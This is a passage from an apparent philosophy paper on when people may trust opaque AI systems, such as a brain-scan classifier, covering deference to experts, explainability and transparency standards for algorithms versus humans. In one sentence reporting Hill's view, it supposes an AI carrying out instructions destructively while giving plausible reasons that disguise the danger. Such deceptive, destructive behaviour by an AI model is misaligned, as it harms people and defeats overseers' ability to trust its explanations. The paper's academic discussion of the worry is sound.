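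The team could give that answer without knowing how the classifier worked, which supports Peters. But it could not give every answer that the real team could. The published paper states the physicists' rules for what to count, such as leaving out any decay with fewer than two charged products, and reports that 37 of the 47 events survived all of them. A rival who thought a rule too strict could argue against it and work out what difference it made. With an opaque classifier, there might be no rule to argue about, and critics would have to guess which kinds of event it treated badly and test each guess. Koskinen is right that something is lost here, though others do not always need it to believe the result.

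Whoever answers for a system also has to answer for how people use it. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) warns that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for unsuitable purposes. She thinks automated tools for assessing research are particularly prone to this, partly because people disagree about what the tools are for. The scan classifier could be misused in a similar way. A developer may have tested it for deciding which scans a doctor should read first, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes. That evidence would be of no use to the patient if the hospital were now recommending surgery based on the label.

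The strong access thesis therefore fails for epistemic trust. It would rule out both the patient's belief in her diagnosis and the physicists' belief in their own paper. A weak thesis is much more plausible: epistemic trust is appropriate only if somebody could, on request, give sufficient reasons to believe the output, and the trustor has good reason to think so. The reasons can come from the case itself, as when a doctor points to the mass on the scan, or from tests on enough similar cases. They need not include how the output was produced, unless nobody could otherwise tell whether it was sound.

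This is a modest requirement. Even the owner of the recipe device from outer space can meet it, because he can cite ten years of good dinners himself. But it rules out some trust that might seem harmless. Suppose the company that made the classifier has closed, and nobody at the hospital knows how the company tested it or has kept a record of its mistakes. The classifier may be as accurate as ever, but the patient no longer has good reason to believe the label until a doctor reads the scan.

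It also isn't enough that somebody could give reasons if nobody ever asks for them. Hardwig notes that scientists rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks suspicious. This is safe partly because colleagues who know the field can spot a suspicious result. Zholia Alemi's patients presumably assumed that she could produce a medical degree on request, but for years nobody checked closely enough to find out that she couldn't. The patient can leave it to other people to question the classifier, but she needs some reason to think that they are doing so.

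## Whether full access would leave anything to trust

The patient relies on other people to check her diagnosis because she can't check it herself. If she had full access to the evidence behind it, she could check it and might not need to trust anyone. This suggests what we can call the *redundancy argument* against the strong access thesis.

1. People place epistemic trust in someone when they depend on that person for a belief they have not checked.
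2. Anyone with full access to the evidence behind an output can check it, so she does not need to depend on anybody else.
3. So if epistemic trust were appropriate only with full access, it would be appropriate only where nobody needed it.

If the argument is sound, the strong thesis resembles a bank's policy of lending only to people who have no use for a loan.

The argument doesn't apply to other kinds of trust. A woman who has gone through every line of her tax return with her accountant still relies on him not to tell the neighbours what she earns, so she still needs affective trust in him. Access can even increase cognitive trust, since a teacher who checks every step of a student's proof may think more highly of the student afterwards.

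### Access that nobody uses

Even for epistemic trust, being able to check something is different from having checked it. Suppose the surgeon has the patient's images on his screen and enough training to read them, but between two operations he reads the neuroradiologist's report instead and believes it. He meets the strong thesis's requirement because he has the evidence and could assess it. He still trusts the neuroradiologist, and this is useful because it saves him ten minutes that another patient needs.

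The strong thesis therefore permits some useful trust. But it is hard to see why an ability the surgeon doesn't use should make his trust appropriate. He might notice if the report put the mass on the wrong side of the head, and the neuroradiologist may take more care because he knows that surgeons can look. Both are reasons to think the report is reliable, but the patient has them too if she knows that a surgeon will see her scan.

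So trust is redundant only if the trustor has actually assessed the evidence. Whether she still has a reason to listen to the expert depends on how well she assessed it.

### More evidence and better judgement

An expert's opinion might be worth more than one's own for two reasons. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes a *database-expert*, who has more evidence, from an *analyst-expert*, who is better at judging what the evidence supports. A friend who has just phoned the station knows more than the passenger about whether her train is late, though he may reason no better than she does. A grandmaster and a beginner looking at the same chessboard have the same evidence, but the grandmaster understands the position better. The neuroradiologist has both advantages over the patient, and giving the patient a disc of her images would remove only the advantage in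 evidence.

For someone who has all the evidence and reasons flawlessly, the expert's opinion adds nothing. Let *q* be the claim that the patient has a meningioma, *E* all the evidence, and *O* the neuroradiologist's opinion. Write P(*q* | *E*) for the probability of *q* given *E*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives

P(*q* | *E*, *O*) = P(*q* | *E*) × P(*O* | *E*, *q*) / P(*O* | *E*).

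If *E* includes everything he had to go on, his opinion depends only on *E* and on things that have nothing to do with her tumour, such as his mood. Given *E*, he is then exactly as likely to hold opinion *O* whether or not she has a tumour. The fraction on the right equals 1, which leaves

P(*q* | *E*, *O*) = P(*q* | *E*).

This is the most convincing version of the redundancy argument, but it requires a great deal of the trustor. *E* has to include her images and whatever the neuroradiologist learned from the thousands of scans he read before hers. She also has to know exactly how probable a tumour is given all of this evidence.

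The beginner at the chessboard has the evidence but reads it badly. The grandmaster announces that White can force mate in six moves. A flawless reasoner would already know this from the position and the rules, but the beginner can't work it out, so he learns a lot from the announcement. Suppose he thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a forced mate. If the grandmaster would announce one in 95 per cent of the positions that contain it and in only 1 per cent of the rest, the beginner should now put the chance at about 96 per cent.

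A defender of the argument could say that the beginner lacks full access, since full access includes the ability to assess the evidence. But people can have that ability to different degrees. The surgeon can read a brain scan, but even after studying this one for an hour, he has a reason to defer to the neuroradiologist if the neuroradiologist is right more often.

The redundancy argument therefore succeeds only against a version of the strong thesis that requires perfect assessment, which nobody achieves. If ordinary competence is enough, trust can still be useful to someone with full access. But the surgeon should defer because the neuroradiologist has the better record, not because of his own access to the evidence, and a patient who cannot read the scan at all can have the same reason.

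### What the scan is worth to each reader

The evidence may be worth little to someone who cannot read it, as a calculation with a simpler, hypothetical classifier shows. This classifier reports only "tumour" or "no tumour", and one in ten of the people the hospital scans has a tumour. It flags 90 per cent of those who have one (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95 per cent of those who do not (its *specificity*). Of every 1,000 people scanned, it flags 90 of the 100 with tumours and 45 of the 900 without. So 90 of the 135 flagged people have a tumour, and a patient who knows only these figures and her own positive result should put her chance of having one at about 67 per cent.

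If the hospital now hands her the scan, the figure stays at 67 per cent. She sees only patches of grey, and nothing she can make out in them is more common on the scans of people with tumours than on those of people without. She would be making a mistake if a pale patch made her feel surer.

A skilled reader can learn a great deal from the same scan. Suppose the neuroradiologist looks for a strip of thickened membrane beside the mass. Among the 135 flagged people, he reports it in 81 of the 90 who have tumours and in 9 of the 45 who do not. When he reports it, the chance of a tumour is 81 in 90, or 90 per cent. When he doesn't, it is 9 in 45, or 20 per cent. Once he tells the patient what he saw, she can revise her own estimate from 67 per cent to 90 or 20 per cent, provided she knows how often his reports of this kind are right.

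She may also know something that he doesn't. Suppose she had radiotherapy to her head as a child, and 30 per cent of the people scanned with that history have a tumour. If the classifier's error rates are the same for them, its positive result now makes a tumour about 89 per cent likely. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds roughly that if one completely trusts an advisor's judgement but has evidence he lacks, one should believe what one expects he would believe if he had it. The patient can tell the neuroradiologist about the radiotherapy and ask again. The classifier accepts only images, so someone else will have to calculate how her history changes the probability.

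### Letting the expert decide

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that *Reflection*, the rule that deferring to an expert means adopting the expert's probabilities, is too strict. The rule fails for *modest* experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to.

One of their examples, adapted to the scan, shows how deferring can differ from copying. The patient thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she has a tumour. She also knows that the neuroradiologist will be 90 per cent confident of a tumour if she has one, and 80 per cent confident that there is none if she doesn't. If he tells her he is 90 per cent confident of a tumour, she should be certain of it rather than copy his figure, because he would be that confident only if she had one. She would still do well to let him decide, because he will think the right answer more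 likely whether or not she has a tumour.

In the reverse of this example, he is only 20 per cent confident that she has a tumour when she has one, and 80 per cent confident when she doesn't. If he bet at even odds on whether she has one, he would lose every time, while she could expect to break even by tossing a coin. Under a popular repair of Reflection, she would adopt the opinions he would hold if he learned that his were the expert's. Dorst and colleagues point out that she could follow this rule and still count as deferring to him, even though he would lose every bet.

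Their alternative is that deferring to an expert means being willing to give him something like power of attorney. For any decision, she expects to do at least as well if his probabilities settle it as she would by using her own. They show that this is equivalent to a condition called *Total Trust*. For every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

𝔼(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*,

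where 𝔼 stands for her own expectation. Let *X* be the width of the tumour. If all she learns is that the neuroradiologist's estimate is at least 30 millimetres, her own estimate should then be at least 30 millimetres. The same holds in the other direction, so if his estimate is at most 20 millimetres, hers should be too.

Half of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose the condition fails, so that on learning his estimate is at least 30 mm, she would expect the tumour to measure only 25 mm. Suppose also that he must choose for her between £1 per millimetre of tumour and a fixed £29.99. Whenever his estimate is 30 mm or more, he will choose the £1 per millimetre, which she expects to be worth £25. She would prefer the fixed sum, so there is at least one decision she should not leave to him.

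The condition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no claims. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities, to which the trustor assigns probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent. A bet would win her 29 in the first case and lose her 3 in the second and 13 in the third, so she expects to lose 0.26. Yet the bet has a positive expected gain under each of the three opinions the expert might hold (6.9, 0.3 and 0.6). She still satisfies the corresponding condition for every yes-or-no claim. Someone could therefore trust an expert on each separate claim and still have good reason not to let him choose for her.

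The scan figures show how much a patient can gain by delegating the decision. Suppose that, by her own values and compared with no surgery, she gains 1 unit from surgery if she has a tumour and loses 3 if she doesn't. Surgery is then worthwhile only if the chance of a tumour is above 75 per cent, so at 67 per cent she should refuse. If the neuroradiologist decides for all 135 flagged people by the same values, he will send the 90 with the thickened membrane to surgery. The 81 with tumours gain 81 units in total and the 9 without lose 27, an average gain of 0.4 units across all 135 people. She should therefore prefer letting him decide to refusing surgery, even though she will never see what he saw.

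The calculation uses the doctor's probabilities and the patient's values. A doctor who cares less than she does about the risks of surgery might decide differently, which would give her reason to hear his estimate and make the choice herself. Most deference is also limited to certain questions. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

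Total Trust concerns only the patient's expectations about how the expert's estimates relate to the truth, not the evidence behind them. She can base these expectations on his record, or on the classifier's. The condition also makes the redundancy argument more precise. If she had assessed all the evidence flawlessly, his best estimates could only match hers, so she would never gain anything by letting him decide, though anyone else might.

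But Total Trust describes what deference is, not when it is appropriate. Zholia Alemi's patients may have expected her estimates to be better than their own and been willing to let her decide. A trustor needs evidence of reliability to have good reason for such an expectation.

### Replacing one's own reasons

The patient can treat the neuroradiologist's word as one more piece of evidence, or she can let it replace her own weighing of the evidence. Some philosophers think trust involves the latter. In a 2014 paper, Arnon Keren argued that reasons for trust are *pre-emptive*, meaning that they replace certain other reasons instead of being weighed against them. He took the idea from Joseph Raz's work on authority. There is little point in two neighbours asking an arbitrator to settle a dispute about a fence unless each then acts on the ruling instead of his own view of the case.

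Linda Zagzebski defends a similar view of belief. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), she and others hold that an authority's judgement should pre-empt one's own reasoning. They argue from track records that if someone is reliably more accurate than you, you are most likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes. Mixing in your own reasons is likely to make you less accurate.

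On this view, someone who reaches the neuroradiologist's conclusion by working through all the evidence herself has not trusted him, even if she asked for his opinion first. That supports the redundancy argument's claim that people trust where they have not checked. But it makes trust depend on what a person does with the evidence, not on whether she has it, so the surgeon with the images on his screen can still set his own reading aside and trust the neuroradiologist.

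The argument from track records shows less than it seems to, because a less accurate opinion can still be useful. Suppose the neuroradiologist is right about 95 scans in 100 and a medical student about 60, each answers only "tumour" or "no tumour", and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 41 scans, and he will be right about 38 of those, so if the student overrules him, she will usually be wrong. But he is right about 93 per cent of the time when they disagree and about 97 per cent when they agree, so someone who weighed both opinions properly would give the same answers as someone who simply followed him, but would know better how confident to be.

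If he had already taken account of everything she noticed, her opinion would be worthless and she would lose nothing by replacing her reasons. The patient who had radiotherapy as a child is different because his reading never included her reason.

Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, also resists Zagzebski's conception of authority. He argues that courts, and anyone else who must be able to publicly justify relying on experts, should use a weaker one. For example, a juror may give great weight to a pathologist's evidence about the time of death, but she should still take into account that a neighbour saw the victim alive an hour later.

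### Checking first and trusting afterwards

If trusting means not weighing the evidence oneself, a demand for explanations may conflict with trust. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that it does. Explanations of an AI system's advice serve their purpose only if the people who use it to make decisions take a deliberative attitude and read them critically. Trusting the system, in Nguyen's sense, means putting questions about its reliability out of mind. If a hospital wants a doctor to trust the classifier and also to scrutinise each of its explanations, she would have to both question it and not question it.

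*Attitudinal Tensions* argues that the explanations cannot help her catch the classifier's next mistake if she no longer reads them critically, even if she scrutinised the classifier before trusting it. The paper accepts that they may still help to trace a malfunction later.

Ferrario and Loi's *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* makes the reply more exact by treating trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. Monitoring is anything people do to check an output after deciding to rely on the system. *Simple trust* is a disposition to rely on something without monitoring it and without any belief about its trustworthiness. *Reflective trust* is only the belief that it is trustworthy. *Paradigmatic trust* combines the disposition to rely without monitoring with the belief in trustworthiness. It is appropriate only if the belief is justified, the system's actual trustworthiness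 helped cause the belief, and the belief is the reason the person monitors less.

Ferrario and Loi describe four doctors who use the same system. One has used it many times, knows the kinds of error it makes, has discussed how it works with the engineers, and now rarely checks it. She has justified paradigmatic trust. An enthusiast also rarely checks it, but only because his colleagues praised it or its screens are easy to use. A careful doctor thinks the system is useful but still checks for obvious errors. A sceptic who joined a few days ago has no view of it yet and checks everything. Ferrario and Loi would not say that a doctor trusts the system if he has read about its excellent test results but wants to supervise it and is not free to.

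On this account, checking first and trusting afterwards is coherent. Ferrario and Loi distinguish what doctors do with a system before clinical use, such as comparing its diagnoses with their own on test cases, from what they do once it advises on real patients. Checks at the earlier stage can justify less monitoring later. But those checks used other people's scans, so for today's patient they are evidence only of the system's reliability. The doctor trusts the system without having looked at the output evidence for this patient, so the redundancy argument does not apply to her.

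Ferrario and Loi do not think explanations contribute much to this sort of trust. Engineers may improve a system by using explanations to find and fix faults, but tests have to show that it has improved, and those tests would justify trust without the explanations. If a doctor uses an explanation to decide whether a suspicious label is a mistake, she is monitoring the system, which is the opposite of trusting it.

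Ferrario and Loi see a better role for explanations in the patient's trust in a doctor and an AI system working together. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a classifier about a photograph of a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it because it is, on average, more accurate than doctors with his experience. An explanation method then shows that the pixels that most influenced the classifier's output are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. His doubts about the classifier make the pair more reliable, so the public can trust AI-assisted medicine only if it can trust at least some doctors not to trust the AI completely. They offer this as a hypothesis for experiments to test, since explanations may not help doctors catch errors.

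*Attitudinal Tensions* also suggests assigning trust and deliberation to different people. If a hospital's classifier read 2,000 scans a month, a separate team could pick 100 of them at random and go through them in full. The doctors could then reasonably rely on the labels without questioning each one, because the team would keep checking. If a new fault made the classifier wrong about one scan in ten, the team would almost certainly find an example within a month. If the fault affected one scan in 50, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance that the team would find no example that month.

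### When to defer to an AI system

Lange asks when people should let an AI system's judgement outweigh a human expert's or their own. He thinks some systems may qualify as *artificial epistemic authorities* because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users in some domain, whether or not they have beliefs. He rejects *AI pre-emptionism*, the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons, because he thinks the standard objections to pre-emption apply more strongly to machines.

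Lange objects that even an excellent authority can overlook something a layperson knows, and he worries that a strong record will lead users to assume an opaque system has already considered whatever they know. He also objects that people who have learned to defer may be unable to see when their authorities have gone wrong. Human experts show that they may be wrong by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but according to Lange, AI systems show no such signs. This seems too sweeping, since a classifier output such as "meningioma, 55 per cent" would express uncertainty, though the figure would be useful only if tests had shown that such figures were accurate. His remaining objection is that a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons about the case.

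In Lange's view, an AI system's output should instead be a *contributory* reason, which people weigh together with the reasons they already have. They should defer by default to a system that qualifies as an authority, and withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
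- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The patient's case could involve all of them. If she has had brain surgery and the hospital tested the classifier on few patients like her, the classifier may be working outside its validated domain. The team that checks samples might find that the classifier keeps mistaking a certain blood vessel for a tumour. The neuroradiologist might see no mass, and the patient may be the only person who remembers her radiotherapy.

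None of this requires full access. To judge whether the classifier took the radiotherapy into account, she needs to know only that its sole input is images. With a system such as Neuro-VL, which also takes questions in ordinary language, users can supply the missing fact and ask for a new assessment, as Lange suggests. It may then be harder to tell whether the fact affected the assessment, and a doctor would have reason to test this by asking the same question with and without it.

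Under Lange's rule, the patient should not defer when the neuroradiologist disagrees with the classifier, but the rule does not specify what she should believe instead. The patient may be able to do better than suspend judgement. In the earlier example, weighing the two reports gave her a definite answer, a 20 per cent chance of a tumour when the classifier flagged the scan and the neuroradiologist did not find the thickened membrane. One would expect this if outputs are contributory reasons.

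Lange thinks few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks, and a way for users to notice when one of the four situations arises. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to question odd results.

He also expects his account to help doctors keep their skills, because they have to watch for reasons not to defer. That depends on how often such reasons come up. If the classifier is good and doctors defer by default, they may go weeks without reading a scan closely. A hospital that wants someone to notice when the classifier makes mistakes may have to make its neuroradiologists read some scans before they see the label.

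## Whether humans and algorithms should meet the same standard

The patient has good reason to believe a diagnosis if somebody could give sufficient reasons for it and she has good reason to think somebody could. This applies equally to the neuroradiologist and the classifier. Many people think, however, that hospitals, banks and courts should ask more of programs than of people. Judges may sentence people without first explaining how their brains weigh evidence, but in 2018 a House of Lords committee said that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks.

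### The case for parity

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) calls the committee's position a double standard.

1. People cannot reveal the processes that lead to their decisions.
2. Others accept those decisions anyway if the decision-maker can give reasons in terms of beliefs and goals.
3. Algorithms can provide reasons of a similar kind.
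4. How much transparency to require should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides.
5. So people should not require algorithms to reveal their inner workings as well.

The examples given for premise 1 are loan officers who favour well-dressed applicants and a judge who settles on a fair outcome and may then look for a precedent. A judge can say how much weight she gave each factor when sentencing, but nobody can say how her brain arrived at those weights.

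For premise 2, they use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The *physical stance* explains behaviour through physics and chemistry, the *design stance* through how a system's parts work together, and the *intentional stance* through beliefs and desires. In their example, Mary stays home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A complete list of her brain states would be a worse explanation for almost every purpose. People want to know why she stayed in instead of going out, and they expect to hear only the reasons that mattered.

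The examples for premise 3 come from Reuben Binns and his colleagues. A car insurer's program could show a driver which factors raised or lowered her predicted risk. It could also show that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done at most a tenth of her driving at night.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations of this sort but object to demands for the inner workings, partly because such demands could keep the most accurate systems out of the areas that would benefit most. The lost benefits could be large. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites research on pretrial jailing decisions in New York. An algorithm that ranked defendants more accurately could in principle allow courts to jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. If only an opaque algorithm could do this, waiting for a full explanation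 would keep many people in jail.

Premise 2 is the weak point, because what people accept may not be good enough. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi's research team thinks that people object to opaque algorithms but not to opaque judges because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, people could correct the mistake by asking less of algorithms or more of judges. If a bank learned that its loan officers were judging applicants by their suits, it would have a reason to supervise them, not to relax its checks on software.

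Zerilli and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish *accreditation-based* auditing, which checks whether a decision-maker has the right qualifications, from *performance-based* auditing, which repeatedly checks how well it does the work. When the stakes are high, as in parole decisions and medical screening, they want strong performance checks for both people and machines. Parity could therefore mean higher standards for doctors. A hospital that followed this advice would regularly compare the neuroradiologist's reports with what surgeons find, as it should for the classifier, rather than rely on his licence alone.

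### Two arguments for asking more of algorithms

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with two arguments. They call one of them the *argument from determination*:

1. Decisions with serious consequences should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost.
2. Sometimes only an explanation of a decision-maker's design shows why a decision went wrong.
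3. It is often feasible to explain an algorithm's design, but seldom that of a human brain.
4. So, by default, people should require more transparency from algorithms.

They support premise 2 with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system for adjusting the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to correct this. That explanation omits what engineers most needed to know, that one faulty sensor could bring down the plane.

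Design can matter in explaining human behaviour too. If a neurological disorder makes a man shout obscenities, people explain the shouting by citing the disorder, not a desire to insult anyone. But neuroscientists can rarely trace a person's beliefs and intentions to the wiring of the brain, whereas engineers can at least try to do the equivalent for an algorithm.

The argument is plausible, but it may not support a double standard. Premise 1 also applies to people, and more is required of algorithms only because more is feasible. The example also concerns investigators and engineers. A passenger could have had good reason to trust the plane without seeing its design, if someone competent had tested what happened when the sensor failed and fixed the problem. So the crash supports giving engineers access to a system's design, mainly so they can make it reliable. This support is weaker for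 the classifier, because engineers could read the Boeing system's rules, while a description of the classifier's layers and weights might not reveal a comparable fault.

Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people are more responsible for what algorithms do because algorithms are easier to redesign than brains. This is a good reason for developers to look hard for faults. They also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. Even if a scanner could record all of the neuroradiologist's thoughts while he read an image, the hospital would have a reason not to use it, because the recording could include private thoughts unrelated to the image.

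Their other argument, the *argument from proper black boxes*, denies that algorithms can always give reasons like Mary's. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs, each recording the colour of one pixel. Somewhere inside, the network might calculate

*x*₁⁷ × (1/*x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅,

and the answer might depend heavily on the result. Nobody can say what this number represents, so nobody can turn it into a belief such as "dogs have four legs".

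On Dennett's account, people can ascribe a belief to a system only if doing so helps predict what the system will do. If turning one pixel blue would change a network's answer for one picture but not for the next, ascribing a belief about blue pixels to the network would predict very little. A simplified model of the network might provide more familiar reasons, but Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody could verify that these were the network's own. They conclude that people must rely on explanations of such systems' design, and so must impose a double standard.

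This is a good objection to premise 3 of the parity argument, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If people ask for reasons and the network can't provide any, it fails the ordinary standard. Explaining its design would not make up for this, because the formula above is not a reason to believe there is a dog in the picture. Evidence that the network is nearly always right about dogs would be. The neuroradiologist's visual system is opaque too, but his colleagues can use the reasons he gives to predict how he will read other scans.

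### Conditions for accepting an opaque expert

Ross thinks both sides should compare algorithms with experts rather than with ordinary people. She sees transparency mainly as a stand-in for trustworthiness, which institutions can establish in other ways.

She does not conclude that hospitals may use any opaque system that works. If mistakes could do significant harm, she proposes three conditions, adapted from Hardwig's account of when laypeople may defer:

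- No person or transparent model has done the task on the scale planned for the opaque one.
- No transparent model could in practice do it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available, and this is not just because nobody has made the effort.

The benefits of success must also exceed both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. Neuroradiologists already read all the scans at the patient's hospital, so a classifier that merely replaced them would not meet the scale condition. A classifier might meet it in a region with 50,000 brain scans a year and two neuroradiologists. At 11 minutes a scan, reading them all would take more than 9,000 hours, far more than two people can work in a year.

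These conditions set a standard for algorithms that people don't apply to experts. Nobody thinks it wrong to consult a good neuroradiologist when an equally good one explains himself better. Ross justifies the difference by arguing that transparency has some value of its own, so a hospital may as well have it if it gives up nothing else. That is a reason to buy the readable classifier, but if the hospital chose an equally accurate opaque one, the patient could still have excellent evidence that the label was correct.

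Ross also considers how anyone could recognise an artificial expert. Professional bodies certify doctors and can strike them off, and standards organisations have begun to develop something similar for AI. But AI lacks the long history that shows whether a method of certification works. She tentatively suggests measuring this history in *epochs* (passes through the training data) instead of years. That seems a poor substitute, because a network can go through the same 10,000 scans a thousand times without being tested on a new one.

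Ross's suggestion of comparing independent models is more promising. If three classifiers are each wrong about one scan in 20, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only about one scan in 8,000. But if all three learned from scans on which a mark in the corner revealed the diagnosis, they may fail on the same patients. She therefore asks for models with different designs and training data.

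### Errors that people can anticipate

The comparison with experts assumes that people know roughly what can go wrong with an expert. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that people lack this knowledge about algorithms. Even if algorithms are as transparent as people, he says, their hidden processes differ. Human processes evolved slowly in similar environments and are much the same in everyone, while those of AI systems vary with their data and goals and change quickly.

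Hill's most dramatic example comes from people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Nobody will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, however obscure human motives are, but some theorists think an AI system might do so as a strange way of carrying out its instructions. If so, its ability to give plausible reasons for its decisions would make things worse by disguising the danger. Hill's argument doesn't depend on that fear. He also worries that algorithms will discriminate by race in new ways that nobody knows to look for, whereas people will go on being racist in predictable ways.

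The patient knows that tired people overlook things, and the neuroradiologist's colleagues know which blood vessels he could mistake for a tumour. Image classifiers have mistaken a scene for a toaster because somebody added a colourful sticker to it, which he wouldn't do however tired he was. So if he and the classifier have both read 1,000 ordinary scans correctly, his colleagues have a better idea of how he will handle an unusual one than of how the classifier will.

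This supports asking for more evidence of the classifier's reliability, including tests on unusual scans and new tests after every update. Looking inside the classifier may help engineers decide what to test, but the patient doesn't need to look inside it. The difference should also shrink if a hospital uses an unchanged classifier for ten years and learns which errors it tends to make. And people may not catch the errors they can predict. If the neuroradiologist takes women's headaches less seriously than men's, a colleague with the same prejudice may agree with him.

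Hill concludes that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency, but denies that this is a double standard, because he would be just as cautious about new kinds of human beings whose minds were as varied and changeable as AI systems.

### Acting on the reasons one gives

Peters defends scientists' use of opaque AI, but argued in 2023 that people can sometimes be more transparent than algorithms because the reasons they give affect what they do next. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant experience. She may be wrong about her own motives, as people often are. But if she hires someone with even less experience the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Knowing this gives her a reason to make experience count from then on, so her explanation may become true of her later decisions, an effect philosophers call *mindshaping*.

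Explanations of an opaque algorithm often come from a second program that has no influence on the first. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the second program cites age, which correlates with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A human official who had cited age would be under some pressure to start basing predictions on age.

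Peters also argues that experts' intuitions often began as rules they learned and practised under criticism. A doctor who can no longer say why a scan worries her may be following good reasons she has forgotten. He claims only that people sometimes live up to the reasons they give, and that this makes some human decisions more transparent than any an opaque algorithm produces.

Mindshaping helps the next applicant more than the one the recruiter has already rejected. If the neuroradiologist made up his reason for today's diagnosis, sticking to it next month won't help today's patient. She would benefit if he had been giving the same reason for years, because it would then probably have influenced how he read her scan. Consistency also doesn't make a reason good. A recruiter who invents a bad excuse and then applies it to everyone becomes more predictable but not fairer.

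Peters's argument therefore supports asking for evidence that explanations reliably predict later decisions. A hospital could note the reasons the neuroradiologist gives in 200 reports and test how well they predict the decisions in the next 200. It could do the same for a program that explains the classifier. A simple program with readable rules would do better than either, because it applies those rules every time.

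### Answering for mistakes and repeating them

A doctor who makes a careless mistake can lose his job or licence, unlike a classifier. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such threats because their motives can interfere with their work. A doctor might want to skip the last few images to watch football, for example. A classifier has no such motives, so on their view sanctions only bring people up to the standard of machines.

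This is right about the classifier but not about its developers, who may be tempted to sell it before they have tested it properly. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the weakness of every algorithm is the people who build it and the choices they make about data and goals. The lack of anyone to punish is therefore a reason for a separate safeguard, in which the hospital names somebody who answers for the system and the developers record who made which choices. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that if a public agency has to explain its decisions to the usual human standard, it stays fully responsible for them even when it has used AI.

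Another objection to parity is that important human decisions often go through committees, whose members challenge one another's reasons. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because people can be satisfied with very poor reasons. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which someone asked to jump a queue for a photocopier. Kleinberg and colleagues report that when the person had five pages, 60 per cent of people agreed if they heard no reason, and 93 per cent if they heard the empty reason that the person had to make copies. But with 20 pages, the empty reason worked about as well as no reason. If people notice empty reasons when they stand to lose a few minutes, a committee deciding on brain surgery might notice them too. The hospital could provide a similar check on the classifier by asking a doctor to argue against its label.

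Algorithms also differ from humans in scale, since one algorithm may make decisions about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country. Decisions that affect more people have higher stakes and so call for a stricter standard, whoever makes them. This answer addresses the number of people affected, but not the fact that a widely used algorithm repeats the same mistake.

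Suppose that neuroradiologists and the classifier each miss 5 per cent of tumours. If two neuroradiologists make independent errors, a patient who gets a second opinion from another hospital has a 0.25 per cent chance that both will miss her tumour. If both hospitals use the same classifier on the same images, the chance is still 5 per cent, because the classifier will give the same answer both times. For two real doctors, the chance is somewhere between these figures, since many doctors learned from the same textbooks.

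When a classifier repeats the same fault in many hospitals, the developer can also correct it in all of them once somebody finds it, while a prejudice that many doctors share may survive years of training courses. Wide use is therefore a reason to run larger tests before hospitals adopt a system, monitor it closely afterwards, and add a second reader who is unlikely to make the same mistakes. It does not give the patient a special reason to see how the classifier reached her label.

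### Running the same case again

The differences discussed so far mostly suggest more caution about algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues point out one that makes algorithms easier to investigate than people. They discuss programs that score job candidates, such as applicants for a sales job. Investigators can find out which data the developers used to train such a program and what they trained it to maximise, such as the revenue each salesperson brings in. Investigators can also change one fact about an applicant, run the program again and see whether the score changes. A manager can say whether he would have hired a woman if she had been a man, but he may be lying or may not know.

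None of this requires understanding how the program works internally. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that people can't tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code and have to run it to find out. But they stress that these benefits depend on laws that make firms keep the program and its training data. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

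Zerilli and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms have a greater potential for transparency than people, so this possible justification for a double standard did not arise. A few months later, Kleinberg and colleagues argued something very close to that claim about transparency, which fills a gap in the parity argument. Zerilli and colleagues also accept that a stricter standard for algorithms would probably be justified if algorithms became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

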